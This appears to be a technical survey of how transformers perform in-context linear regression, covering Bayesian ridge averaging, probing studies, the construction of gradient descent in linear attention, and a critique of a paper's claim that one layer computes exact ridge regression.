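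The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, lacks this symmetry. With independent Laplace weights, the transformer had a lower error than the baselines on prompts of up to about 25 examples. It also did better with exponential weights, on prompts of up to about 30, but that comparison is less informative because exponential weights are always positive. At the rate Cao and colleagues used, the weights have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 2, so before any examples, predicting with the mean weights gives half the error of predicting zero. Ridge with a penalty centred on the mean would share this advantage, but Cao and colleagues did not include it.

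Cao and colleagues' noise experiments have a similar weakness. Bernoulli, exponential, gamma and Poisson noise all have a positive mean, which shifts the answers upwards. None of the baselines has an intercept to absorb the shift, but a transformer can learn to add a constant. They also treat absolute-error regression as the maximum-likelihood method for exponential noise. Exponential noise is never negative, so maximum likelihood also requires that no fitted value exceed its answer, and their baseline does not enforce this.

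Student-t noise with two degrees of freedom gives stronger evidence, because it is symmetric around zero and has infinite variance. As the prompt grew, the transformer's error fell, while least squares and ridge did not improve. Only one of the two absolute-error solvers improved, and by less than the transformer. With three degrees of freedom, where the variance is finite, the transformer only matched the baselines. Cao and colleagues trained and scored the models in the main noise experiments by absolute error, so the ideal prediction there was the posterior median. They did not compute the exact Bayesian prediction for any of these cases, so it is unclear how much further the transformer could have improved.

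### When the noise level is unknown

So far the noise variance has been the same in every prompt. Suppose instead that each prompt has one of several variances σ₁², …, σ_K², with probabilities p₁, …, p_K, and that the model does not receive this information. If the variance were known to be σₖ², the best prediction would be the ridge prediction ŷₖ with λₖ = σₖ²/τ². Averaging over the possibilities gives

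ŷ = Σₖ πₖŷₖ, with πₖ proportional to pₖ · p(y | X, σₖ²).

The factor p(y | X, σₖ²) measures how well the noise variance σₖ² fits the prompt. Given the inputs and this variance, the answers are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance τ²XXᵀ + σₖ²I.

In the worked prompt, the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) have the answers 4 and 1, and the query is (1, 1). Let τ² = 1, and let the noise variance be 1 or 9 with equal probability. XXᵀ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so the answers have variances 5 and 2 under the lower noise level and 13 and 10 under the higher one. Leaving out the common factor 1/2π, their densities are

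- noise variance 1: exp(−16/10 − 1/4)/√10 ≈ 0.0497
- noise variance 9: exp(−16/26 − 1/20)/√130 ≈ 0.0451

The two levels therefore get weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. Ridge with λ = 1 predicts 2.1, and ridge with λ = 9 predicts 8/13 + 1/10 ≈ 0.715. The best prediction is their weighted average, about 1.44.

This predictor is no longer linear in y, because the answers also affect the weights. The best rule that is linear in y uses the average noise variance, 5, and so is ridge with λ = 5. Scaling the answers separates the two:

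| Answers | Weight of noise variance 1 | Best prediction | Ridge, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.52 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.03 | 1.52 | 2.11 |

Doubling the original answers raises the best prediction by only 5 per cent, because such large answers are much more likely under the higher noise level. The shrinkage test also gives a different λ in each direction. For the original prompt, the averaged weights are about (1.13, 0.31), compared with (2, 1) for least squares, which implies λ ≈ 3.1 in the first direction and λ ≈ 2.2 in the second. An experimenter who expected one λ for all directions would reject ridge, even though the model was averaging two ridge solutions optimally.

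Similar averages arise whenever prompts come from several kinds of problem. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), the weight vector uses either all the dimensions or only half of them, there is no noise, and the best estimate is a weighted average of two least-squares solutions. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that transformers trained on mixtures of dense, sparse and other regression problems could match models trained on one kind alone. As it points out, a Bayesian predictor does not have to identify the kind of problem first and solve it afterwards, because the average does both at once. More noise makes identification slower. With three families of functions and noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that the probability left on the wrong families fell more slowly as the noise increased. (If the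 prior is a finite list of weight vectors, the average runs over that list, and the result is not ridge at all.)

### Setting λ from the prompt

A transformer could approximate the average without computing these probabilities. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, construct one that works much like a statistician using a validation set:

1. It divides the prompt examples into a training part and a validation part.
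2. It fits K ridge regressions to the training part in parallel, each with its own λ.
3. It measures the squared error of each fit on the validation part.
4. It outputs a weighted average of the fits whose error is close to the lowest.

For K noise levels, the selection takes only three layers, and the number of attention heads grows in proportion to K. Bai and colleagues prove that, when n and d are large enough, the expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times (log K / n)^(1/3). Halving this bound takes eight times as many examples.

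Validation also wastes information on short prompts. In the worked prompt, a fit to the first example gives the second coordinate zero weight at any λ. Every fit therefore predicts 0 for the second example, whose answer is 1, so the validation error is the same for every λ. The Bayesian weights use both examples for fitting and for comparing noise levels, so they can still slightly favour one noise level.

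Bai and colleagues also trained a GPT-2-style model on 20-dimensional prompts whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. The regression weights have variance 1/d, so the matching values of λ, on the scale used here, are 0.2 and 5. At every prompt length up to 40 examples, this single model came close to the correctly tuned ridge predictor for both noise levels. With 20 examples, it did better across the two levels than ridge with any fixed λ. Models trained on only one noise level were nearly optimal at that level and worse at the other. The model trained on both must therefore adapt to the prompt, but the result does not show whether it uses validation, Bayesian averaging or something else.

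Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, studied a simpler network whose workings are easier to analyse. It has up to seven layers of linear attention, one head per layer and no feed-forward networks. Each prompt had 20 examples in 10 dimensions, weights of variance 1, and its own noise level. They compared the trained networks with three ridge baselines:

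- Constant ridge uses one λ for all prompts, tuned for each mixture of noise levels.
- Adaptive ridge estimates the noise variance from the least-squares errors, as Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/(n − d), and uses the estimate as λ.
- Tuned ridge also multiplies this estimate by a factor and caps it, with both numbers tuned for each mixture.

The table gives each method's squared error minus that of a ridge predictor given the true noise variance. The column headings give the noise's standard deviation, so "1 or 3" corresponds to the variances 1 and 9 in the worked example.

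| Method | 1 or 3 | 1, 3 or 5 | Uniform from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ridge | 0.222 | 0.422 | 0.365 |
| Adaptive ridge | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| Tuned ridge | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| GD++, 7 layers | 0.222 | 0.422 | 0.344 |
| Diagonal linear transformer, 7 layers | 0.018 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Full linear transformer, 7 layers | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.047 |

With noise of 1 or 3, the full network had less than half the excess error of tuned ridge, and five layers were enough to beat it. For noise spread evenly between 0 and 3, however, tuned ridge did slightly better, scoring 0.023 to the full network's 0.025. A method that doesn't have access to the true noise level can't be expected to reach zero on this measure. Vladymyrov and colleagues did not compute the score of the exact Bayesian average, so how close 0.010 is to the optimum is unknown.

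GD++ is a restricted linear transformer that runs a form of gradient descent, and its prediction is linear in y. The best linear rule for mixed noise is ridge regression with one fixed λ, which explains why GD++ does about as well as constant ridge and stops improving with depth.

The less restricted networks avoid this limit by letting the size of the answers affect later computation. In the version with diagonal matrices, a layer can multiply every answer by 1 + ωΣyᵢ², where ω is a trained number. If ω is negative, larger answers produce stronger shrinkage. This suits the problem because, for long prompts with evenly spread inputs, XᵀX is close to nI, so ridge is close to least squares multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, in a suitable limit of long prompts, two layers can produce exactly the correct shrinkage for two noise levels. Another term lets the answers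 modify the inputs, which in effect makes the gradient steps smaller when the noise is high.

None of this requires a separate ridge fit for each noise level, but it does not guarantee good predictions at new levels. After training on noise of 1 or 3, the full network had lower error at those two levels, but the diagonal network had lower error at levels not used in training.

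## Do trained transformers predict what ridge predicts?

With Gaussian weights and noise, the best possible prediction is a ridge prediction, but training is not guaranteed to reach it. Comparing average errors is a weak test because two methods can have the same average error and still disagree on individual prompts. Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions themselves, and their results are the original evidence that trained transformers behave like ridge regression.

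### Two measures of agreement

Take two procedures that each turn a prompt into a prediction for a query. Their squared prediction difference is

SPD = E[(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²],

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two predictions and the average runs over random prompts and queries. The true answer does not appear in the formula, so two procedures that make identical mistakes have a difference of zero.

The second measure, the implicit linear weight difference, compares weight vectors. A transformer does not output a weight vector, so the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed, collects the model's predictions for many queries, and fits a linear function to them by least squares. The fitted vector ŵ₁ is in effect the model's weight vector. The measure is the average over prompts of ‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖², where ŵ₂ is the weight vector of the predictor being compared with the model.

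The prediction difference and the weight difference are equal if both procedures are linear in the query and the queries are standard Gaussian, because the average of ((ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)ᵀx_q)² then equals ‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖². If the model's prediction is not linear in the query, the prediction difference also includes the non-linear part, which the weight difference omits. Akyürek and colleagues divided both measures by d, as Garg and colleagues did with the squared error.

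### Large networks

The main experiments used 8 dimensions, standard Gaussian inputs and weights, 40 pairs per prompt and 500,000 training steps. Akyürek and colleagues tried networks with 1 to 16 layers, widths from 16 to 1,024 and up to 8 heads. The lowest validation error came from 16 layers, width 512 and 4 heads. They compared this network with

- ridge regression at several values of λ, including least squares at λ = 0
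- one gradient step on all the examples together
- a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes one step per example
- the average answer of the three nearest neighbours, either unweighted or weighted by closeness.

On noiseless prompts, the network differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures for almost every number of examples. The other methods differed more from the network, especially nearest neighbours. The network also matched least squares with fewer than eight examples, where least squares takes the minimum-norm solution. Garg and colleagues found two further signs of the minimum-norm rule in their own model. It predicted close to zero when the query was orthogonal to every prompt input, and its error was 0.001 or less when the query repeated a prompt input.

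A difference below 0.01 does not by itself show that λ is zero. With four noiseless examples in eight dimensions, least squares and ridge with λ = 0.1 differ by less than 0.003 on average. With eight examples, where XᵀX often has an eigenvalue close to zero, the difference rises to about 0.07.

Akyürek and colleagues then added noise and varied both its variance σ² and the variance τ² of the weights. They compared the network's predictions with ridge's on prompts with fewer than eight examples. In every combination, the ridge parameter that best matched the network was σ²/τ², the value that makes ridge the posterior mean. More noise relative to the weights led to more shrinkage, although the network was never given a ridge penalty.

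This result only ranks the values of λ that were tested, and neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. When σ² = τ² = 1 and the prompt has four examples, ridge with λ = 1 and ridge with λ = 2 differ by only about 0.01. The experiment shows that λ follows the noise, but it does not determine its exact value.

The network's predictions were also not exactly linear in the query, whereas ridge's are. Akyürek and colleagues fitted a linear function to the network's predictions and measured the fit by R², the share of the predictions' variance that the function explains. The fit was imperfect on short prompts and improved as the number of examples approached eight. This may be partly because predictions on short prompts are small. After one noiseless example, the least-squares prediction has only an eighth of the variance of the true answer, so a small non-linear error makes up a larger share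 of the prediction's variance.

### Small networks and the appearance of a penalty

Depth changed which method came closest. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks of different depths on noiseless prompts and chose the best width and number of heads for each:

| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

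The noise variance was zero, so the best λ was also zero. The Bayesian argument therefore cannot explain why the shallow networks resembled ridge.

A procedure that runs out of steps could produce it. After k gradient steps from zero, with the factor 1/n absorbed into the step size η, the component of the weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s is 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ times its least-squares value. Ridge multiplies the same value by s/(s + λ). For η = 0.05 the factors are:

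| Eigenvalue | 4 steps | Ridge, λ = 4 | 16 steps | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Gradient descent and ridge regression both recover well-sampled directions first, and taking more gradient steps has much the same effect as lowering λ. Imprecise arithmetic could also lead a trained transformer to behave like ridge regression. Dividing by a small eigenvalue of XᵀX magnifies any error in the network's internal version of Xᵀy, so a network with such errors predicts better if it shrinks its weight estimates along weakly sampled directions.

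The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The comparison also included no gradient descent with several steps over the whole prompt, so ridge was the main candidate between one crude step and full least squares. (Later studies compared networks layer by layer with many gradient steps and with Newton's method.)

The poor match at one layer probably has a simpler cause. Each xᵢ and yᵢ is a separate token, but the gradient step needs their product yᵢxᵢ. A network normally uses one attention layer to bring the two together, so a one-layer network has no layer left for comparing the products with the query.

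Width had a similar effect to depth. Networks began to resemble ridge at width 16 for 8-dimensional problems and at width 32 for 16-dimensional ones. Akyürek and colleagues had also proved that a transformer can update a ridge solution one example at a time, but their construction stores a d × d matrix in a token. When d = 8, this symmetric matrix has 36 separate entries, more than a token with 16 coordinates can easily hold, so the narrow networks must have used a method that needs less storage.

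### Linear and softmax attention

Goel, Kohli and Somvanshi (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Linear vs. Quadratic Attention Models*, repeated the depth comparison for two kinds of attention. The prompts had ten noiseless examples in five dimensions. Each network had width 256 and four heads, and the results cover five training runs per network. "Shifted" inputs have a different variance in each coordinate, from 0.5 to 1.75.

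| Layers | Softmax | Linear | Softmax, shifted | Linear, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

These are squared errors divided by d. Going from one layer to six lowered the error more than twentyfold, while the type of attention made little difference. At one layer, linear attention had the lower error in Goel and colleagues' figures, although they write that softmax was slightly better, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. At six layers, the linear networks made 90 per cent of their improvement within 480,000 training prompts, compared with 800,000 for softmax, but the two were trained with different learning rates and batch sizes.

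Goel and colleagues attribute the poor one-layer results to the limits of a single gradient step. However, one step with the best fixed step size would have an error of 0.375 on these prompts, about half that of the one-layer networks. The networks did not match even one good step, as in the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues.

The shifted inputs raised the networks' errors by 3 to 13 per cent. They also raised the average variance of the answers by 15 per cent, so no network's error grew relative to that variance. The shift was mild, with the largest input variance only 3.5 times the smallest. The ratio was 400 for the skewed inputs on which Garg and colleagues' model stopped improving after 10 examples.

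Ten examples completely determine five weights, so the study measures how precisely the networks solve the problem but provides little evidence about which rule they follow on ambiguous prompts. At the same ratio of examples to dimensions, Garg and colleagues' model had an error at least fifty times lower, but it had twice as many layers and was trained on more than thirty times as many prompts.

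"Linear attention" also means something different here than in most of the theory. Goel and colleagues set negative entries of the queries and keys to zero, squared the rest, and kept the division that makes the attention weights add up to one. When they used plain dot products instead, even a six-layer network failed to learn, with an error near 1. Vladymyrov and colleagues successfully trained networks with plain dot products, but without the division. The division is therefore a likely cause of the failure, since the sum of plain dot products it divides by can be close to zero or negative.

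### Looking for the intermediate quantities

Akyürek and colleagues used probes on a four-dimensional problem to find out how a network arrives at its predictions. A probe is a small network trained to reconstruct a chosen quantity from the hidden vectors of a trained model whose weights stay fixed. Their probes took a weighted average of one layer's vectors across the prompt, using the same weights for every prompt, and passed it through either a linear map or a two-layer network. The targets were Xᵀy and the least-squares weight vector.

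The probe could not recover either target from the input layer, but Xᵀy became recoverable around layer 7 and the weight vector around layer 12. The probe averages the tokens before it applies any non-linear operation, so it could not have multiplied each xᵢ by its own yᵢ. The model must have combined them by layer 7. The two-layer probe did better than the linear one, so the model encodes both quantities non-linearly, unlike the constructions in the proofs.

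As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on problems in which every weight was always 1. The answer is then the sum of the inputs, and the model needs no examples. When they gave this model prompts with random weights, the probes recovered the targets much less accurately, so a flexible probe cannot extract these quantities from just any transformer. But the control model could solve its training problems without retaining the answers in its prompts, so the comparison does not show whether the original model computes the weight vector or only keeps enough information for the probe to compute it. The gap of about five layers between the two targets is evidence that the model computes the vector itself.

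Several algorithms compute Xᵀy before the weights, so the order doesn't show which one the model uses. In gradient descent, the first step from zero is proportional to Xᵀy, and repeated steps lead to the least-squares weights. The closed-form solution multiplies Xᵀy by an inverse matrix. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the quantity the probe decodes. Testing that would require changing the encoded weight vector and checking whether the prediction changes to match.

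### The same answers by different steps

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes and the algorithm it uses. Akyürek and colleagues apply this distinction to their own evidence, using agreement measures to study what the transformer computes and probes to study which algorithm it uses.

However closely a transformer's predictions match those of ridge, the match cannot show how the transformer computes them. A program can compute ridge predictions by inverting a matrix, running gradient descent on the penalised error until it converges, updating the ridge solution one example at a time, or solving the dual problem for the coefficients aᵢ. All four methods give the same predictions. Bai and colleagues constructed a transformer that approximates ridge to any chosen precision, but their proof does not show which method transformers learn in training.

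Transformers with the same architecture and training target may learn different methods. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes small linear-attention transformers trained to output the least-squares estimate. They can perform the division in that estimate through layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each token's vector to a fixed spread. Some of the trained networks relied mainly on this mechanism, but the network from one training run may not have used it to divide.

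### Prompts unlike the training data

Learning rules that make the same predictions on familiar prompts can differ on unfamiliar ones. Hill, Eyre and Creager (*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, 2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on 20-dimensional inputs that all lay in one 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from the orthogonal subspace. Least squares works equally well in both subspaces, but the model's error rose sharply. When they mixed inputs from the two subspaces, the error grew gradually with the share from the unfamiliar one. They conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain what transformers do.

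The result rules out a general-purpose solver that works in every direction, but the network could still be using a solver specialised to the ten training directions, because it never learned to process the other ten. Hill and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which the model ignores the unfamiliar part of each input and applies least squares to the rest. The model's errors did not match that version's predictions. This does not rule out every specialised solver, because a network that processes the unfamiliar part incorrectly, instead of ignoring it, would not match those predictions either.

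They found much the same failure when they restricted the weight vectors to a subspace and left the inputs unrestricted. The Bayesian account predicts the failure in this case, because if no training problem has weight in certain directions, the posterior mean gives those directions no weight, whatever the prompt contains.

Even on familiar prompts, once there were more examples than dimensions, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. The ridge baseline's error was higher by a similar margin. The transformer therefore could not have been computing least squares exactly, but it could have been approximating it.

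In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) measured this limit. They separate the statistical question of whether a model makes the best prediction from noisy or scarce data from the numerical question of whether it solves a fully determined problem to machine precision. On noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions, the squared error of their transformers levelled off near 10⁻⁸, with little improvement between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller. When the weight vectors became ten times as large, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of 10⁸, while the larger scale alone would account for a factor of only 100.

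Liu and colleagues trace the problem to multiplication, which every regression algorithm needs. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and to apply linear maps with errors of about 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer only got its error down to 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. They also prove that a single softmax attention head cannot square its inputs exactly.

The construction by Akyürek and colleagues illustrates how approximate multiplication can depend on scale. It uses GeLU, a curved function in the feed-forward network, and the approximation

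xy ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(x + y) − GeLU(x) − GeLU(y)).

For x = y = 0.1, this gives 0.0099 instead of 0.01. For x = y = 1, it gives 0.34 instead of 1, and for x = y = 3, it gives 0.01 instead of 9. A network can shrink its numbers before multiplying them and enlarge the result afterwards, but it has to learn a suitable scale from the training data.

GeLU cannot be the only cause of the failure on large numbers, because the networks Naim and colleagues trained without feed-forward layers did as well as complete ones and failed in the same way. Training on a wider spread of functions let their models handle larger values but made them less accurate on small ones, as one would expect of an approximation fitted to the range of the training data.

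## Gradient descent inside attention layers

Linear attention multiplies exactly, because its output consists of products of keys, queries and values, whereas a feed-forward network can only approximate multiplication. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that these products are enough for one layer to perform one exact step of gradient descent on the prompt examples.

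### One layer as one step

Their tokens are the pairs eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ), with (x_q, 0) for the query. A linear attention layer adds to every token the vector

P Σᵢ W_V eᵢ (W_K eᵢ · W_Q eⱼ),

where the sum runs over the prompt examples and P is one more trained matrix, applied to the output. The construction sets the matrices as follows, with w₀ as the weight vector from which gradient descent starts:

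| Matrix | Entries | What it does to a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| W_K and W_Q | Identity in the block for x, zero elsewhere | Gives (x, 0) |
| W_V | Bottom row (w₀ᵀ, −1), zero elsewhere | Gives (0, w₀ᵀx − y) |
| P | η/n times the identity | Multiplies by η/n |

The dot product of key and query is then xᵢ·xⱼ, and the value is the error that w₀ makes on example i. The layer changes the answer yⱼ to

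yⱼ + (η/n) Σᵢ (w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = yⱼ − Δwᵀxⱼ,

where Δw = −(η/n) Σᵢ (w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ is exactly the change that one gradient step makes to the weights. No token ever contains Δw itself. Adding Δw to the weights and subtracting Δwᵀxⱼ from each answer leave the same errors, so the layer can change the answers and keep w₀.

If w₀ = 0, the answer entry of each example ends up holding the part of the answer that the step has not yet explained, and the query's entry holds the prediction with its sign reversed. A second layer with the same matrices takes the next step on the remaining errors. In the worked prompt, with η = 0.5, the entries change like this:

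| Token | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Query (1, 1) | 0 | −2.25 | −2.4375 |

The predictions are 2.25 and 2.4375, the same as after one and two ordinary gradient steps, and they approach the least-squares prediction of 3. From the second layer on, the query's answer entry is no longer zero, so a mask must exclude the query from the sum over examples.

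### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on noiseless prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They compared each layer with one step of gradient descent, using the step size η that minimized average error over 10,000 prompts. The layer and the gradient step had the same error, and their predictions and implied weight vectors agreed almost perfectly.

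Different procedures can make the same predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained matrices with the constructed ones. Only the products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V affect the output, and scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves it unchanged. After correcting for this factor, they found that the trained products looked like the constructed ones, and that a network with the average of the two had the same error as either. When they changed the scale of the inputs or of the weight vectors, the trained layer's error grew in the same way as the gradient step's. When they applied a trained layer repeatedly, its error diverged, as did gradient descent's, because the best step size for a single step can be too large to repeat. After they reduced both updates by a quarter, the two errors fell together for 50 steps.

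Softmax attention fits the construction less well. For small scores u, exp(u) is about 1 + u, so a softmax head adds an unwanted average of the values to the gradient term. A second head can subtract this average, and the weights of trained two-head layers showed the expected cancellation. These layers came much closer to the gradient step than one-head layers did, but their error was still higher than the gradient step's. Layer normalisation also raised the error on familiar prompts.

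When each xᵢ and yᵢ was a separate token, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the network's error dropped during training, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive only to the next token. This is consistent with the first layer copying each answer next to its input and only the second layer taking the gradient step.

### Deeper networks and GD++

With two or more layers, trained linear networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could explain most of the difference with a single extra number γ. In their variant, GD++, each layer changes the answers as before and also changes the inputs:

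xⱼ ← (I − γXᵀX)xⱼ.

One attention head can do both if the value also includes xᵢ and P multiplies that part by −γ. An eigenvalue s of XᵀX then becomes s(1 − γs)² in the next layer. This reduces large eigenvalues much more than small ones, so a single step size suits all directions better.

For prompts with 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.712 across 10,000 prompts, and a trained two-layer network used γ = 0.099. The formula changes this range to about 0.095 to 1.50, which lowers the ratio of largest to smallest from 80 to 16.

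GD++ also makes better use of depth. After k plain steps, the share of a component still unexplained is a polynomial of degree k in s. With GD++ the eigenvalue seen by each layer has three times the degree of the one before, so the total degree is 4 after two layers and 121 after five. (Newton's method for inverting a matrix has a similar advantage.)

The evidence for GD++ is strongest in networks that apply one layer repeatedly, where averaging the trained and constructed weights again left the error unchanged. For a network with five layers and separate weights, von Oswald and colleagues tuned two GD++ parameters per layer, η and γ, and closely matched the network's predictions. But averaging the weights no longer reliably left the error unchanged, so the evidence for these networks comes mainly from the similar predictions.

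*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* calls such networks mesa-optimizers, meaning that they "learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass". *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer and whose objective may differ from the one used in training. In the regression networks, the inner objective is the squared error on the prompt examples, while training minimises the squared error on the query. These objectives conflict when answers are noisy, because fully minimising the inner error gives least squares, whereas ridge predicts the query better. The network takes only one step per layer, so its optimization is not an open-ended search, and nothing in the construction checks whether the error has become small enough.

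### The best that a single layer can do

Von Oswald and colleagues found gradient steps in attention layers by experiment and left noisy answers to later work. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that no single linear attention layer does better than one gradient step when the inputs and weights are standard Gaussian, whether or not the answers are noisy.

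Their proof starts from the ridge solution. The training loss of the layer equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge weights with λ = σ²/τ². Training therefore pulls the layer towards ridge regression, but the layer can only form fixed linear combinations of the sums Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, Σ yᵢxᵢ and Σ yᵢ². Two symmetries then determine the best combination:

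- Reversing the signs of w and of the noise gives an equally probable prompt in which all answers and the ridge weights change sign. Only Σ yᵢxᵢ changes sign with them, so the other two sums are of no use.
- Rotating the inputs and w together also gives an equally probable prompt, so the layer should treat all directions alike.

What remains is ŵ = a Σ yᵢxᵢ = aXᵀy, a gradient step from zero. Without noise, Xᵀy = XᵀXw, and the average squared error of the weights is

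E‖w − aXᵀXw‖² = d − 2a·nd + a²·nd(n + d + 1).

This uses two averages. The average of XᵀX is nI. Its square is a sum over pairs of examples, in which each of the n(n − 1) pairs of different examples contributes I on average and each of the n pairs of an example with itself contributes (d + 2)I, for a total of n(n + d + 1)I. The error is lowest at

a = 1/(n + d + 1), where it equals d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1).

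Ott (2025) derives the same best step in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. For d = 8 and n = 16, the step reduces the error from 8 to 72/25 = 2.88, while least squares reduces it to zero. Reducing the error to 0.08, one per cent of its initial value, takes 891 examples with the layer and eight with least squares.

If the answers have noise of variance σ² and the weights have variance 1, the error formula gains the term a²σ²nd. The best step size becomes a = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²), so noise shrinks the prediction, much as it raises the best λ in ridge regression.

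Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, solve the case in which the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let cᵢ be the variance of the inputs along direction i. Without noise, the best layer takes the component of Xᵀy along that direction and divides it by

(n + 1)cᵢ + Σₖ cₖ.

This is a preconditioned gradient step, because the step size differs between directions. With 20 examples and variances of 4 and 1, the divisors are 89 and 26, while the matching entries of XᵀX are 80 and 20 on average. The layer therefore shrinks the estimate more in the direction with lower variance, as ridge does, even though there is no noise. It has to shrink the estimate because the XᵀX of a particular prompt can be far from the average, and the layer cannot correct for that.

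Ridge regression inverts a matrix computed from each prompt, whereas the preconditioner is part of the trained weights and stays the same for every prompt. A change in prompt length alone can make the learned step a poor choice. If a layer with d = 8 has learned the best step for 16 examples, a = 1/25, and then receives 40, the error formula gives 7.49, hardly better than always predicting zero. If the layer divides its sum by the number of examples, as Ahn and colleagues' layer does, the error falls to 1.77, compared with 1.47 for the best step at that length.

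Neither proof shows that training finds the optimum. Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett proved in 2023 that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, reaches the optimum. All these results assume a new random weight vector for every prompt. A layer trained on only a few weight vectors can learn a different rule.

The match between trained layers and gradient descent is weaker evidence about transformers in general than it first seems, because a single linear attention layer can implement few other algorithms. Mahankali and colleagues show that even when a randomly drawn neural network generates the answers instead of a linear function, the best layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression, though the step size may differ.

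### A claim of exact ridge regression

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) make a much stronger claim about the same kind of layer. Their first lemma is that a single layer of multi-head linear attention, trained to the optimum, makes exactly the same predictions as ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². They use this to argue that models with larger attention heads tolerate larger changes in the distribution of problems.

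The lemma cannot be correct as worded. With d = 8, n = 16, and weight and noise variances of 1, the best gradient step has an average error of 8 × 10/26 ≈ 3.08. Least squares has an error of 8/7 ≈ 1.14, and ridge has a lower error still. As the noise goes to zero, the layer's error approaches 2.88, while the ridge error approaches zero. Adding heads doesn't remove this difference, because their summed output is still a fixed linear combination of the same three sums, and ridge requires the inverse of XᵀX + λI.

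Zhang and colleagues base the lemma on the one-layer results of 2023. In the proof, they state that the layer takes one gradient step on the penalised error, but then substitute the weights that minimise this error, which one step does not generally reach. They list the lemma among the results they checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. A Lean check guarantees only that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, so the formal version must either assume that the substitution is valid or be weaker than the lemma in the text. Their numerical test of the main bound could not have revealed the problem, because it simulates ridge regression and not a trained attention layer.

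The lemma is a reasonable approximation when prompts are much longer than d, because XᵀX is then close to nI and both methods give nearly Xᵀy/n. It is also correct about which predictor training moves the layer towards.

### Why gradient steps do not shrink like ridge

On a short prompt, the two methods imply different weights. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s by s/(s + λ), which never exceeds one. The best single layer multiplies it by s/(n + d + 1), which has no upper limit. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is typically near 38, so the layer overshoots the least-squares component along that eigenvector by about half.

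Taking more steps with a suitable η removes the overshoot but does not produce the ridge factors. After k steps from zero, with 1/n absorbed into η, the factor for a direction with eigenvalue s is 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ. The worked prompt has eigenvalues 4 and 1, for which ridge with λ = 1 gives the factors 0.8 and 0.5. With η = 0.2, one step gives 0.8 and 0.2, and three steps give 0.992 and 0.488. The first direction matches ridge after exactly one step, but the second comes closest after three, when the first is almost at least squares.

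Changing the step size does not make gradient descent match ridge. If two or more equal steps leave half of the second component unexplained, they leave at most a sixteenth of the first, whereas ridge leaves a fifth. Steps of different sizes are more flexible, but after k steps the unexplained share is still a polynomial of degree at most k in the eigenvalue s, while for ridge it is λ/(s + λ). Because the polynomial equals 1 at s = 0, it can agree with the ridge share at no more than k positive eigenvalues. A fixed stack of k plain steps can therefore approximate ridge over a range of eigenvalues but cannot reproduce it for every prompt.

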